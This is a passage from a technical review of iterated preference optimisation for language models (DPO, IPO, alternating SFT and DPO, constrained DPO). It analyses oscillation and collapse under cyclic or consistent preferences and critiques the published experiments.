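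Because the formula uses average win rates, the top-ranked response can depend on how often the sampler draws each one. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer a short answer to a thorough one, 51% prefer the short answer to a friendly one, and 99% prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one. If the sampler draws all three equally often, the thorough answer has a win rate of 66% and the short one 51%, even though a majority prefers the short answer to each of the others. If 98% of the samples are short answers, the short answer ranks first.

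DPO's best policy also depends on the sampler unless the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as Chen and colleagues prove.

### Three answers in a circle

Now suppose the preferences form a circle. Labellers prefer short to thorough, thorough to friendly and friendly to short, each by 80% to 20%. Let β be 0.1, and let the policy start at 50% short, 30% thorough and 20% friendly. After each round, the new policy becomes both the sampler and the reference model.

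In the first round, the short answer's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53, where a comparison with itself counts as a tie. The win rates of the thorough and friendly answers are 0.41 and 0.56. The update multiplies the short answer's odds relative to the thorough answer by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, and the friendly answer's by $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the second row of the table, and repeating the calculation gives the remaining rows.

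| Round | Short | Thorough | Friendly | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | Short |
| 1 | 58.1% | 10.5% | 31.4% | Short |
| 2 | 18.6% | 2.8% | 78.5% | Friendly |
| 3 | 1.3% | 11.7% | 86.9% | Friendly |
| 4 | 0.1% | 70.6% | 29.3% | Thorough |
| 5 | 0.1% | 97.8% | 2.0% | Thorough |
| 6 | 2.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% | Thorough |
| 7 | 30.2% | 69.8% | under 0.1% | Thorough |
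| 8 | 89.7% | 10.3% | under 0.1% | Short |

The policy's most likely answer changes from short to friendly to thorough and back to short, even though the labellers' preferences never change. Once most of the samples are short answers, the friendly answer has the highest win rate because it beats them. The other two changes happen in the same way. If the dataset were fixed and covered all three pairs equally, the same preferences would leave the policy at its starting odds.

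### When the loop oscillates

Chen and colleagues use two parameters, each between 0 and 1, to set how closely the sampler and the reference model follow the current policy $\pi_t$. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of samples that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution. The self-reference parameter α makes the reference model proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$. At α = 0 the reference model stays fixed at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and at α = 1 it is the current policy.

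For a symmetrical circle of three responses, with a uniform fixed reference and a uniform fixed sampler, the equal mix is a fixed point: a policy that starts there stays there. Let $a$ be the amount by which each majority exceeds 50%, so that $a=0.3$ in the example. Near the equal mix, each round rotates a small deviation around that point and multiplies its size by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}}.$$

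The policy oscillates if this factor is above 1. In the example it is 2, and each round rotates the deviation by 60 degrees. More self-reference, a larger on-policy share, a smaller β and larger majorities all raise the factor. Full self-reference is always unstable if any samples come from the policy.

The next table gives the on-policy share above which small deviations grow for the 80% circle at β = 0.1. The values come from this condition and its counterpart for DPO.

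| Self-reference α | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 58% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 (always renewed) | 0% | 0% |

A fixed reference model therefore doesn't guarantee stability. Including some fixed data in training helps, at least in theory. With a fixed uniform reference and 30% on-policy data, IPO starts from the same uneven policy and brings the probability of every answer to between 32% and 35% within four rounds.

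Chen and colleagues also prove that the IPO loop converges to a single policy from any starting point, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert_2<1.$$

Here the norm is the largest factor by which $P$, with $\tfrac12$ subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. The paper describes the norm as measuring the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, but it is also positive for preferences with a perfectly consistent ranking. For two responses and an 80% majority it is 0.3, although two responses can't form a cycle. Meeting the condition therefore avoids oscillation, but failing it doesn't show that a loop will oscillate.

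### Collapse when the preferences are consistent

If the preferences have a clear order, the loop tends to fail in a different way, with one response taking nearly all the probability. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, meaning that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as either of them. They also require some difference between neighbouring responses, to rule out ties throughout. With full self-reference, the top response's probability approaches 1.

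Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 60% of labellers prefer A. A's win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's, whichever policy the comparison responses are sampled from. At β = 0.1, one round of IPO adds 1 to the log-odds of A, which raises A's probability from 50% to 73%. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the second and third rounds also add 1 each, and A's probability rises to 88% and then 95%. Repeated rounds therefore remove the moderation that made IPO attractive when labellers disagree. DPO adds about 4 to the log-odds per round, so A's probability reaches 98% after the first.

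For preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, $n$ fully trained rounds of DPO at β, with the reference model renewed each round, give the same policy as one round at β/$n$. A developer who keeps β constant across rounds therefore gradually removes the penalty. Partial self-reference limits this effect. In the 60% example, IPO's log-odds settle at 1/(1 − α), so A's probability levels off at 88% for α = 0.5 and above 99.99% for α = 0.9.

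The paper also lists on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, but the case for this is weaker. In the two-response example, the sampler makes no difference. In the paper's simulations, raising the on-policy share slightly increased the final policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability.

### Which results hold for DPO

DPO's best policy has no such formula when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the proofs for DPO are harder and some results are weaker.

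| Result | For IPO | For DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation around a symmetrical circle | Factor contains $a^2b^2\lambda^2/3$ | Holds, with $16a^2b^2\lambda^2/3$ |
| Guaranteed convergence | Moderately cautious condition | Much stricter condition, and assumes bounded scores |
| Collapse under consistent preferences | Holds | Holds, with stronger assumptions about the gaps for full self-reference |
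| Sampling top responses more often widens the gaps between them | Holds for individual pairs, under a condition on the preferences | Holds only for weighted averages of gaps and small changes in sampling |

The factor of 16 means that DPO starts to oscillate at a quarter of the update strength that IPO needs, which corresponds to a β four times as large. This happens because the shape of the sigmoid near an even split makes DPO turn a small majority into a margin about four times as large as IPO does.

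The convergence result weakens most when DPO replaces IPO. For the 80% circle with a fixed reference model and a 30% on-policy share, IPO becomes unstable below β = 0.052, and the theorem guarantees convergence above 0.078. DPO becomes unstable below about 0.21, but its theorem guarantees convergence only above a threshold of at least 22. No developer would use a β that large, so the DPO theorem offers little practical guidance.

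### Simulations on human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the theory by simulation, without training a language model. They took 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer and four responses to each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five rated qualities at random and used the sigmoid to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of the resulting sets of preferences, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive, and they left out the remaining third. They then applied the update formula for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities.

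On the cyclic sets, the policy's average variance over time rose with self-reference and with the product $b\lambda$, as the theory predicts. The results varied widely between sets because not every cycle produces oscillation at the same settings. With DPO, self-reference made little difference on average, while β and the on-policy share had the largest effects. On the consistent sets, smaller β and more self-reference produced more concentrated policies.

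One of the published examples doesn't fit the theory. The paper reports that one cyclic set fails to converge at α = 0.9 and $b\lambda=0.4$. But the same kind of stability calculation, applied to the printed preferences, shows that swings near the fixed point shrink by at least 9% a round, so the policy should settle. The printed setting may be a mistake. The other example, at α = 0.45 and $b\lambda=8$, is well inside the range where oscillation should occur.

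The group also replaced the exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. Oscillation and collapse both still occurred despite the noise. But when the swings were strong, different runs peaked at different times, and averaging them flattened the curve. Reporting only the mean of several training runs could therefore hide oscillation present in every one.

### How common cycles are

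Cycles occur in 1.6% of the simulated prompts, compared with the 62.5% expected if a coin toss decided each of the six comparisons among four responses. The 1.6% depends on how the simulation builds preferences. Judging every pair by the same quality, or by the same weighted sum of qualities, would give each response one score and remove all the cycles. Chen and colleagues say that cycles are common in practice, but this experiment doesn't establish how often real labellers produce them. Measuring that would require repeated comparisons of at least three responses to the same prompt, which HH-RLHF, for example, doesn't have.

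Two objectives with firm, opposed labels and fixed weights can't produce a cycle. If helpfulness has a weight of 60% and harmlessness 40%, the more helpful response is preferred in every disputed pair, and a ranking by helpfulness has no cycles. A cycle requires at least three objectives or groups, or labels that are firmer on some pairs than on others. A cycle is therefore unlikely to explain why a model swings between helpfulness and harmlessness alone.

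The choice of labeller also matters, because preferences based on a reward model's scores can't form a cycle. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (01.AI, 2024) describes sampling 16 responses per prompt and using a reward model to form a preference pair from them. Repeated training on such pairs risks collapse, but any oscillation would need a cause other than cyclic preferences. Human labellers, or a language model that compares two responses directly, could still produce cycles.

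### Whether training runs for enough rounds

01.AI first trained Yi-Lightning on a fixed dataset, then ran two rounds of online DPO. When preferences among three responses form a cycle and the policy is near an equal mix of them, no setting rotates the policy by more than 90 degrees a round, so a full turn takes at least four rounds. Two rounds could change which response is most likely, but a developer would see at most one reversal and could not tell it from forgetting.

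*TPMM-DPO* went one round further, training a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. After each round, a reward model scored new responses, and the experimenters swapped 10% of the labels at random. The model's win rate against the SFT model peaked in the second round and fell in the third. The paper attributes the fall to label noise and errors that accumulate in the reference model. A single rise and fall on one objective is not oscillation. Cyclic preferences are also an unlikely cause, because the labels came from one reward model.

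The theory also assumes that every round reaches its best policy. *TPMM-DPO* trained for only one epoch per round at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which may leave the policy well short of that point. Smaller policy changes in each round slow the rotation, so a turn would take even more rounds.

A further assumption is that every response, however rare, is eventually sampled and compared. In the worked example, the short answer's probability falls to 0.06% in round 4, so sixteen samples would have about a 1% chance of including it. Without it, the labellers see only thorough and friendly answers, and the thorough answer wins. A real training loop could therefore get stuck when the formula predicts that the cycle will continue, and the developer would see collapse even though the preferences are circular.

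These conditions make lasting oscillation from cyclic preferences possible but unlikely in short pipelines that use a single reward model. The risk is greater in a system that keeps retraining on direct comparisons of its own responses, uses a small β and has little fixed data.

### Renewing the reference model on fixed data

A developer can also update the reference model without collecting new responses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues call this trust-region DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025). A soft update moves the reference model's parameters a fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step. A hard update replaces the reference model with the policy after a set number of steps.

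Renewing the reference model is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, which Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest becomes hard to reverse as the margin grows and the loss flattens. Renewal restores the gradient. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, while both forms of renewal made those sequences less likely.

They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge responses and corrects the scores for length. DPO scored 18.2% with a fixed reference model, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. IPO scored 14.4%, 29.5% and 28.1% respectively. Updating the reference model acts partly like lowering β, which could explain some of these gains. However, they also report better ratings at the same KL divergence from the original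 SFT model, so a weaker penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

How often the reference model is updated matters a great deal. The table shows how GPT-4 judged 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models trained with hard updates against those trained with ordinary DPO. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Steps between updates | HH-RLHF: wins, losses | Forum-post summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
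| 64 | 29.6%, 51.0% | 30.4%, 59.6% |
| 128 | 39.8%, 40.0% | 36.8%, 49.8% |
| 256 | 41.0%, 35.0% | 42.4%, 44.8% |
| 512 | 41.8%, 34.2% | 47.4%, 42.0% |

Frequent renewal probably did harm because it kept removing the restraint on pairs the policy had already learned. The pairs never changed, so the on-policy share was zero and the circular mechanism could not operate. These experiments are therefore evidence about drift and displacement, but they can't show whether renewal is safe when the policy also generates the data.

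### Methods that seek an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies, and its goal is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. For the symmetrical circle, that policy is the equal mix a maximal lottery also chooses. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that NLHF without a KL penalty uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

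Training may not reach an equilibrium even when that is its goal. In the worked example, the equal mix is already a fixed point of the IPO loop, but the policy moves away from it because the steps are too large. With fully on-policy data, the loop's fixed points depend only on the original reference model, the preferences and the ratio $b/(1-\alpha)$. This ratio is 10 both for a fixed reference model with β = 0.1 and for α = 0.75 with β = 0.4, so the two settings have the same fixed points. On the 80% circle, however, small deviations grow by 73% a round with the first setting and shrink by 13% with the second. Partial renewal can therefore steady the loop, provided that the developer also raises β.

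Equilibrium methods also have drawbacks. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that these methods need fresh samples from the policy, so developers can't apply them directly to a fixed dataset. An equilibrium may also be a poor policy. Choosing at random among a short, a thorough and a friendly answer is harmless, but if one of the three answers in a preference cycle is dangerous, the equilibrium mixture could still give it to a third of the people who ask.

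## Alternating optimisation

Alternating optimisation trains on two losses in turn, switching by batch or by epoch, whereas joint training adds them together. The two losses can be SFT and DPO, with the SFT steps meant to counteract the drift that DPO produces even with a single preference. They can also be the DPO losses of two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly all of the published support comes from switching between SFT and DPO, and it is only weak evidence about switching between conflicting objectives.

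### SFT and DPO in LookAlike

In *LookAlike*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues trained models to write the wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions. A good wrong option follows from a specific mistake. For example, a pupil who calculates 13% of 40 instead of 130% should get 5.2, but a model trained only with SFT gave 12. They trained for two tasks: writing the wrong answer that follows from a given mistake, and describing the mistake behind a given wrong answer.

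A teacher wrote the chosen response in each preference pair. The experiments compared two sources of rejected responses. "Human" pairs use the other wrong answers or mistakes that teachers wrote for the same question. "Mined" pairs use model outputs that don't exactly match the teacher's text.

Over a few epochs of plain DPO, the model's descriptions of mistakes grew longer and less like the teachers' descriptions. Parikh and colleagues therefore alternated the losses in two ways:

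- **By batch:** even-numbered batches use the SFT loss and odd-numbered batches use the DPO loss.
- **By epoch:** a full epoch of DPO is followed by a full epoch of SFT.

With either schedule, the current model generates new rejected responses after every epoch, so the mined pairs reflect its latest mistakes.

The ablation compares alternation with DPOP and RPO, the two losses that add a term for the chosen response. A generated wrong answer counts as a match only if it is identical to the teacher's. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the generated descriptions of mistakes are equivalent to the teachers'.

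| Training | Wrong answers, human pairs | Wrong answers, mined pairs | Mistakes, human pairs | Mistakes, mined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 47.68 | 47.98 | 53.96 | 49.34 |
| DPOP | 47.80 | 49.38 | 52.74 | 49.44 |
| RPO | 49.14 | 49.60 | 52.44 | 49.66 |
| Alternation by batch | 49.66 | 50.84 | 55.74 | 57.18 |
| Alternation by epoch | 51.44 | 51.56 | 57.02 | 56.64 |

For wrong answers, the full method scores 51.56, which is 3.88 points above plain DPO on human pairs. Alternation by epoch accounts for 3.76 of those points without any mined pairs. The mined pairs therefore contribute little to the gain, but they are still useful because they need no extra annotation. For describing mistakes, mined pairs did worse than human pairs until alternation raised the score by almost eight points.

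These results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, one narrow task and 1,434 questions for pupils aged 10 to 13. The five test sets together contain roughly 2,600 wrong answers, so each score has a sampling error of about one point. Batch alternation's half-point lead over RPO on human pairs could therefore be due to chance. The judge is another weak point, since its agreement on the method's descriptions was moderate with one human annotator and low with the other.

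### What the LookAlike comparison leaves open

Parikh and colleagues argue that alternation works better than a joint loss because the SFT and DPO gradients in RPO can conflict, but they didn't measure those gradients. A simpler explanation is that the SFT loss had too little weight in their RPO runs. They tried only one RPO setting, with an SFT weight of 0.005β, or 0.0025 at their β of 0.5. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the chosen response's probability with a weight of 0.25, so the SFT term adds only 1% to that push. In the alternating runs, every SFT step uses the SFT loss at full weight. Their DPOP runs also used a small penalty weight, 0.1.

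The alternating and joint runs in the ablation therefore differ greatly in the amount of SFT, as well as in whether they alternate the losses or add them. A joint loss with an SFT weight near 1 might have worked as well as alternation. The amount of DPO may also differ. If all the runs had the same number of epochs, alternating by epoch would have halved the number of DPO steps, which could be an advantage when DPO degrades the model after a few epochs.

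Long blocks do little harm in *LookAlike*, which alternates by epoch, because each block mostly trains the model in the same direction as the one before. SFT trains it to reproduce the teacher's response, and DPO trains it to prefer the same response. An SFT epoch takes about 500 steps, ten times the block length that made the two-response model swing widely, but that model had opposite labels.

### The gap that sequential training can leave

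*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, by Fernando, Shen and colleagues, addresses a different problem. Developers usually run SFT and DPO one after the other, and the second stage can undo part of the first.

The paper's proof that this can leave a lasting gap from the best weighted sum of the two losses uses a model with a single parameter θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The losses are

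$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

DPO lowers θ and SFT raises it. With equal weights, the best compromise is θ = −5, where the average loss is 2.58.

Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and runs DPO first. The DPO gradient is strong at first and fades once θ falls below about −10. When SFT starts, its gradient is near full strength, and it stays strong until θ approaches 0. If the DPO stage was long enough for θ to pass −10, each SFT step is at least as large as the corresponding DPO step. An equal number of SFT steps therefore undoes the DPO training and returns θ to 0 or beyond, where the average loss is at least 2.85.

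The two examples have different prompts and don't contradict each other. They conflict only because the model has one parameter for both, an extreme case of objectives sharing parameters. A real network has many more parameters, so the theorem shows that a lasting gap is possible, but not that it is typical.

### How ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT choose the next loss

Fernando and colleagues propose two alternating methods. Let $w$ be the weight the developer gives to DPO. At each step, one of them, ALRIGHT, trains on DPO with probability $w$ and on SFT with probability $1-w$. The average step therefore equals a step on the weighted sum $w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$.

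For a run of $T$ steps with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap from the best weighted sum shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 reduces this bound by a factor of five. The proof assumes that the model scores each response by a linear function of fixed, bounded features. This holds if developers train only the network's last layer, but not if they train the full network or use LoRA adapters. The assumption makes both losses convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The bound also depends on the distance to the best parameters, which has to be finite. Pure DPO on unanimous labels has no finite optimum, so the guarantee then needs a limit on the size of the parameters.

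MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that is further from its own best value. At each step it compares

$$w\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^*\big) \quad\text{with}\quad (1-w)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}^*\big)$$

and trains on whichever is larger. The starred values come from two earlier runs, each on one loss alone. Fernando and colleagues prove no convergence result for MAXRIGHT.

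Unlike a weighted sum, MAXRIGHT aims to minimise the larger of two shortfalls. The earlier models have win rates of (70, 60), (60, 70) and (64, 64). The best value on each objective is 70, so their larger shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6. MAXRIGHT's criterion therefore selects the third model, which no weighted sum of the scores would select.

Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of computation, so a lighter version does it only every $k$ steps. In between, it uses the last stored value of the loss that it isn't training on. Suppose the stored DPO shortfall is 1.0. The algorithm keeps training on SFT until the SFT shortfall is below 1.0, even if the true DPO shortfall has risen to 2.0. On Pythia-1B, checking at every step kept the model close to the intended trade-off, while checking every 1,000 steps produced large oscillations between the two losses. These oscillations are the nearest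 published counterpart to the swings in the two-response model, although they involve SFT and one preference rather than two preferences.

### Results and computing costs

The main test trained Llama-3-8B. DPO used preference pairs from a version of HH-RLHF, and SFT used instructions with answers from GPT-4. The sequential runs did SFT before DPO and split four epochs between them 3:1, 2:2 or 1:3. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

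| Method | Win rate at $w$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | MMLU at $w$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2, 65.6, 59.4 | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9, 84.2, 88.4 | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3, 85.8, 87.3 | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6, 86.1, 83.8 | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 |

The large difference is between sequential training and the other methods. ALRIGHT's average win rate is 87.1% and the weighted sum's is 84.8%, though the weighted sum is ahead at $w$ = 0.75. Nearly all the reported win rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests at most 640 test prompts and a sampling error of at least 1.4 points. ALRIGHT's lead at $w$ = 0.25 is probably too large to be sampling error, but a single comparison doesn't establish a general advantage over the weighted sum.

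The win rates are also an odd measure of forgetting. The sequential runs ended with DPO on HH-RLHF, so they should have done well on its prompts if the judge rewarded preference learning, but they did worst. A likely reason is that the judge favours the style of GPT-4's answers, which the model learned during SFT and kept only when SFT continued alongside DPO. If so, the result is good evidence for continued SFT but poor evidence that alternation helps a model learn preferences.

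Alternation needed less compute than the weighted sum in these experiments. The weighted sum took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama-3-8B and up to 53% longer on Pythia-1B, where it also raised GPU utilisation by up to 37%. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little overhead and sometimes finished sooner than sequential training. However, the weighted-sum and alternating runs stopped once they reached a target, while the sequential runs always ran for all their epochs. MAXRIGHT also needs the two preliminary runs, though developers can reuse the results of those runs for other weights.

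A developer can add the SFT and DPO losses without using the extra memory, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. They can compute the SFT gradient, discard the intermediate values, compute the DPO gradient and then take one step. The argument that alternating saves memory and compute mostly doesn't apply to two preference objectives, because both datasets have the same format and a shuffled batch containing pairs from each needs no more of either than a batch from one.

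### Is alternation just a weighted sum?

An obvious objection to alternation is that frequent switching with small steps amounts to the same thing as adding the losses. To check this, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gradients, η the learning rate, and $H_2$ the matrix that describes how $g_2$ changes as the parameters move. A step on the first loss followed by a step on the second gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta-\eta\,(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2 H_2\,g_1.$$

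The first two terms equal one gradient step on the summed loss. Alternation adds only the last term, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. If training uses both orders equally often, this term averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$, a weak pull towards parameters at which the two gradients align. This pull might be useful, but it is tiny at the learning rates that DPO needs.

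The objection therefore seems right for fixed, frequent alternation. ALRIGHT's convergence theorem even depends on it, because the theorem guarantees convergence to the optimum of the weighted sum. The objection also weakens the claim that alternation prevents the cancellation between opposite labels that Yao and colleagues describe. Alternation removes the cancellation within a step, but the next step reverses most of the change. On the locked-car pair, switching at every step keeps the policy between 49% and 51%, practically where the sum would leave it.

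Even when each step computes the gradient of only one loss, the optimiser can still follow something close to the gradient of their sum, because it may combine gradients from several steps. Adam, the usual choice, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. The common setting gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.1 and reduces the weights of older ones by 10% per step. If two losses share an optimiser and alternate by batch, each update consists of 53% of the current loss's gradient and 47% of the other's.

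Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size. When two losses are summed, one with gradients ten times as large as the other's dominates the update. When the losses alternate in long blocks, Adam gradually adjusts to the current loss, so both losses can move the parameters by similar amounts. This could be why alternating by epoch did better than alternating by batch in three of the four comparisons in *LookAlike*. Separate optimiser states for the two losses would have the same effect without long blocks, and a developer could also get it by choosing better weights for a sum.

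Alternation has a more robust benefit when one of the losses is SFT. Every SFT step raises the likelihood of the chosen response, with a gradient that does not shrink as the margin grows, and so limits likelihood displacement. An SFT term in a joint loss does the same if its weight is large enough, so the main benefit of alternation is that it makes it harder to set that weight too low by accident.

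Strict alternation is also steadier than random choice. In the two-response model, drawing one label at random for each step made the probability of A vary far more than strict alternation did. ALRIGHT's random choice adds this kind of noise, which *LookAlike*'s even and odd batches avoid.

### Switching between two preference objectives

No published experiment appears to compare repeated alternation between two preference objectives with joint training on the same pairs. Ordinary training on a shuffled mixture is close to alternation, since with a batch size of one, each step would train on a randomly chosen objective, as in ALRIGHT. Any new effect would have to come from training on each objective for longer blocks, choosing the next objective by its current loss, or changing the reference model at each switch.

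In theory, the choice of reference model makes a large difference. Suppose 80% of helpfulness labels favour explaining how to open the locked car, 80% of safety labels favour refusing, and the original model is equally likely to do either. At β = 0.1, full training on helpfulness gives the explanation log-odds of +13.9. If full training on safety then uses the original model as its reference, the log-odds fall to −13.9 and the effect of the helpfulness training is lost. If it uses the helpfulness-trained model instead, the log-odds fall by 13.9 to zero, an even split.

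The same holds for any two rewards that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Each fully trained block multiplies its reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two blocks with a renewed reference give

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta}\,e^{r_2/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimal policy for the sum of the rewards, and it doesn't depend on the order. But the policy still shifts back and forth within a cycle. Each further cycle adds both rewards again, so preferences that the objectives share grow without limit, as in repeated rounds of DPO.

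Real training falls short of this. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* updated the reference model at the start of each stage, but helpfulness and harmlessness still partly displaced each other on HH-RLHF. The formula assumes that each block reaches its optimum for every possible response, while a real block changes shared parameters using only a few thousand pairs. The second stage's loss does not penalise the damage these changes do to the first objective.

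Developers can sometimes divide the preferences so that a later stage is less likely to undo an earlier one. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first trains a model to choose the best strategy for a mathematics problem. It then trains the model on pairs that follow the same strategy and differ in how well they carry it out, so the second set of labels never ranks one strategy above another. But the method doesn't return to the first stage, so it provides no evidence about alternating between the two.

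### Alternating between the model and the weights

Some methods alternate between updating the model and updating the weights on its objectives. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) does this for groups of people that disagree with one another, to minimise the DPO loss of the worst-served group. At each step, the algorithm draws a pair from one group, increases that group's weight according to its loss on the pair, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and then updates the model using the new weight. Because the algorithm draws small groups less often, it corrects for group size so that they don't lose influence.

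In the trade example, pooled DPO nearly always gives the majority's answer. If the model can't tell the groups apart, minimising the worst group's loss gives an even split whatever the groups' sizes, because any move towards one answer makes the other group worse off. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this compromise by adding the group to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. They report better results for the worst-served groups on global opinion data, but acknowledge that protecting the worst group can lower average performance.

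Changing the weights could in principle make the model fit one group's preferences and then the other's. For the even split, a calculation with small, noise-free steps shows that these swings shrink. The policy may overshoot if the weights change quickly, but the DPO loss pulls it back more strongly the further it goes, and it settles.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, instead treat safety as a limit. They maximise helpfulness while keeping the average "cost" of responses, a score for harm, at or below zero. The method first trains a helpful model $\pi_h$ with ordinary DPO. It then alternates between training the policy on safety pairs and adjusting a multiplier λ, which sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. With $y_s$ for the safer response and $y_u$ for the less safe one, the original reference model cancels out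 of their loss, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_h(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_h(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is DPO on the safety pairs, with the helpful model as its reference and β/λ in place of β. The method is therefore a second DPO stage, with an outer loop that adjusts its strength. Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and on how far the final policy exceeds the limit. In their own experiments, the method performs about as well as the strongest earlier method that also trains only two models.

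The outer loop can cause oscillation if it adjusts λ too quickly. In an invented example, the model starts out equally likely to explain how to open the car or to refuse. Explaining has a reward 0.2 higher than refusing and a cost of +1, while refusing has a cost of −1, so the limit allows explanations at most half the time. Let $p$ be the probability of an explanation and β be 0.1. After each round of full training, λ changes by η times the average cost, $2p-1$, but never falls below zero.

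| Round | Explains, η = 0.05 | Explains, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (λ = 0) | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 78% | 7% |
| 3 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 59% | 7% |
| 5 | 54% | 88% |

The policy approaches the 50% limit with the smaller η, but with the larger one each correction overshoots, and the policy switches between mostly explaining and almost always refusing for as long as training continues. Both columns use the same preferences and data. In this example, the balance is stable only if η is below 0.2, and a smaller β lowers that threshold because the policy then reacts more strongly to any change in λ.

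## Warm-up stages and the order in which preferences enter

A warm-up stage trains the model on something simpler before it trains on the full set of objectives. Unlike alternation, a warm-up usually happens only once, so its benefit depends on how much of what the model learns from it lasts through later training. The term covers several practices, which guard against different instabilities.

### Four practices called warm-up

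| Practice | Instability it could prevent | Does it change DPO's optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the learning rate gradually from near zero | Large, poorly directed first steps | No |
| SFT before DPO | Falling probability of the chosen response | Yes, because the SFT model becomes the reference |
| DPO on one objective before the others | Competing updates before the model has learned either objective | Yes, if the next stage renews the reference |
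| Starting each round from the previous round's model | Losing what earlier rounds taught | Only if the round also renews the reference |

Learning-rate warm-up helps because Adam's running averages are unreliable during the first few batches. It can't resolve a conflict between objectives, because it doesn't change the loss function. When the data isn't shuffled, warm-up slightly favours whichever objective comes later. In the two-response model with 50 helpfulness steps and then 50 safety steps, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten steps lowers the final probability of response A from 27% to 22%.

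The active-learning study by Vu and colleagues is an example of the last practice. It ran six rounds, each training only on its own 300 new labels, so earlier labels could influence the policy only through the parameters carried over. The reference model stayed fixed throughout. The study's own method began with a "warm-up round", which used the first 300 labels on randomly chosen comparisons because the networks that later chose comparisons had no data to train on yet.

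Carrying the model over does not by itself protect the weakest objective. The methods in the study's main comparison used the same training procedure but chose comparisons differently. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward on the weaker objective still ranged from 1.58 to 6.74 across methods. On HelpSteer, it ranged only from 52.88 to 53.10. These results don't show how much the warm start contributed, because no method restarted from the original model.

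### Why the starting point matters to DPO

In theory, DPO's optimal policy depends on the reference model and the preferences, not on the parameters training starts from. Real training stops well short of that optimum, so the starting parameters also affect which responses gain probability.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one small DPO step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, η the learning rate and $m$ the margin. In terms of log-probabilities, the result is

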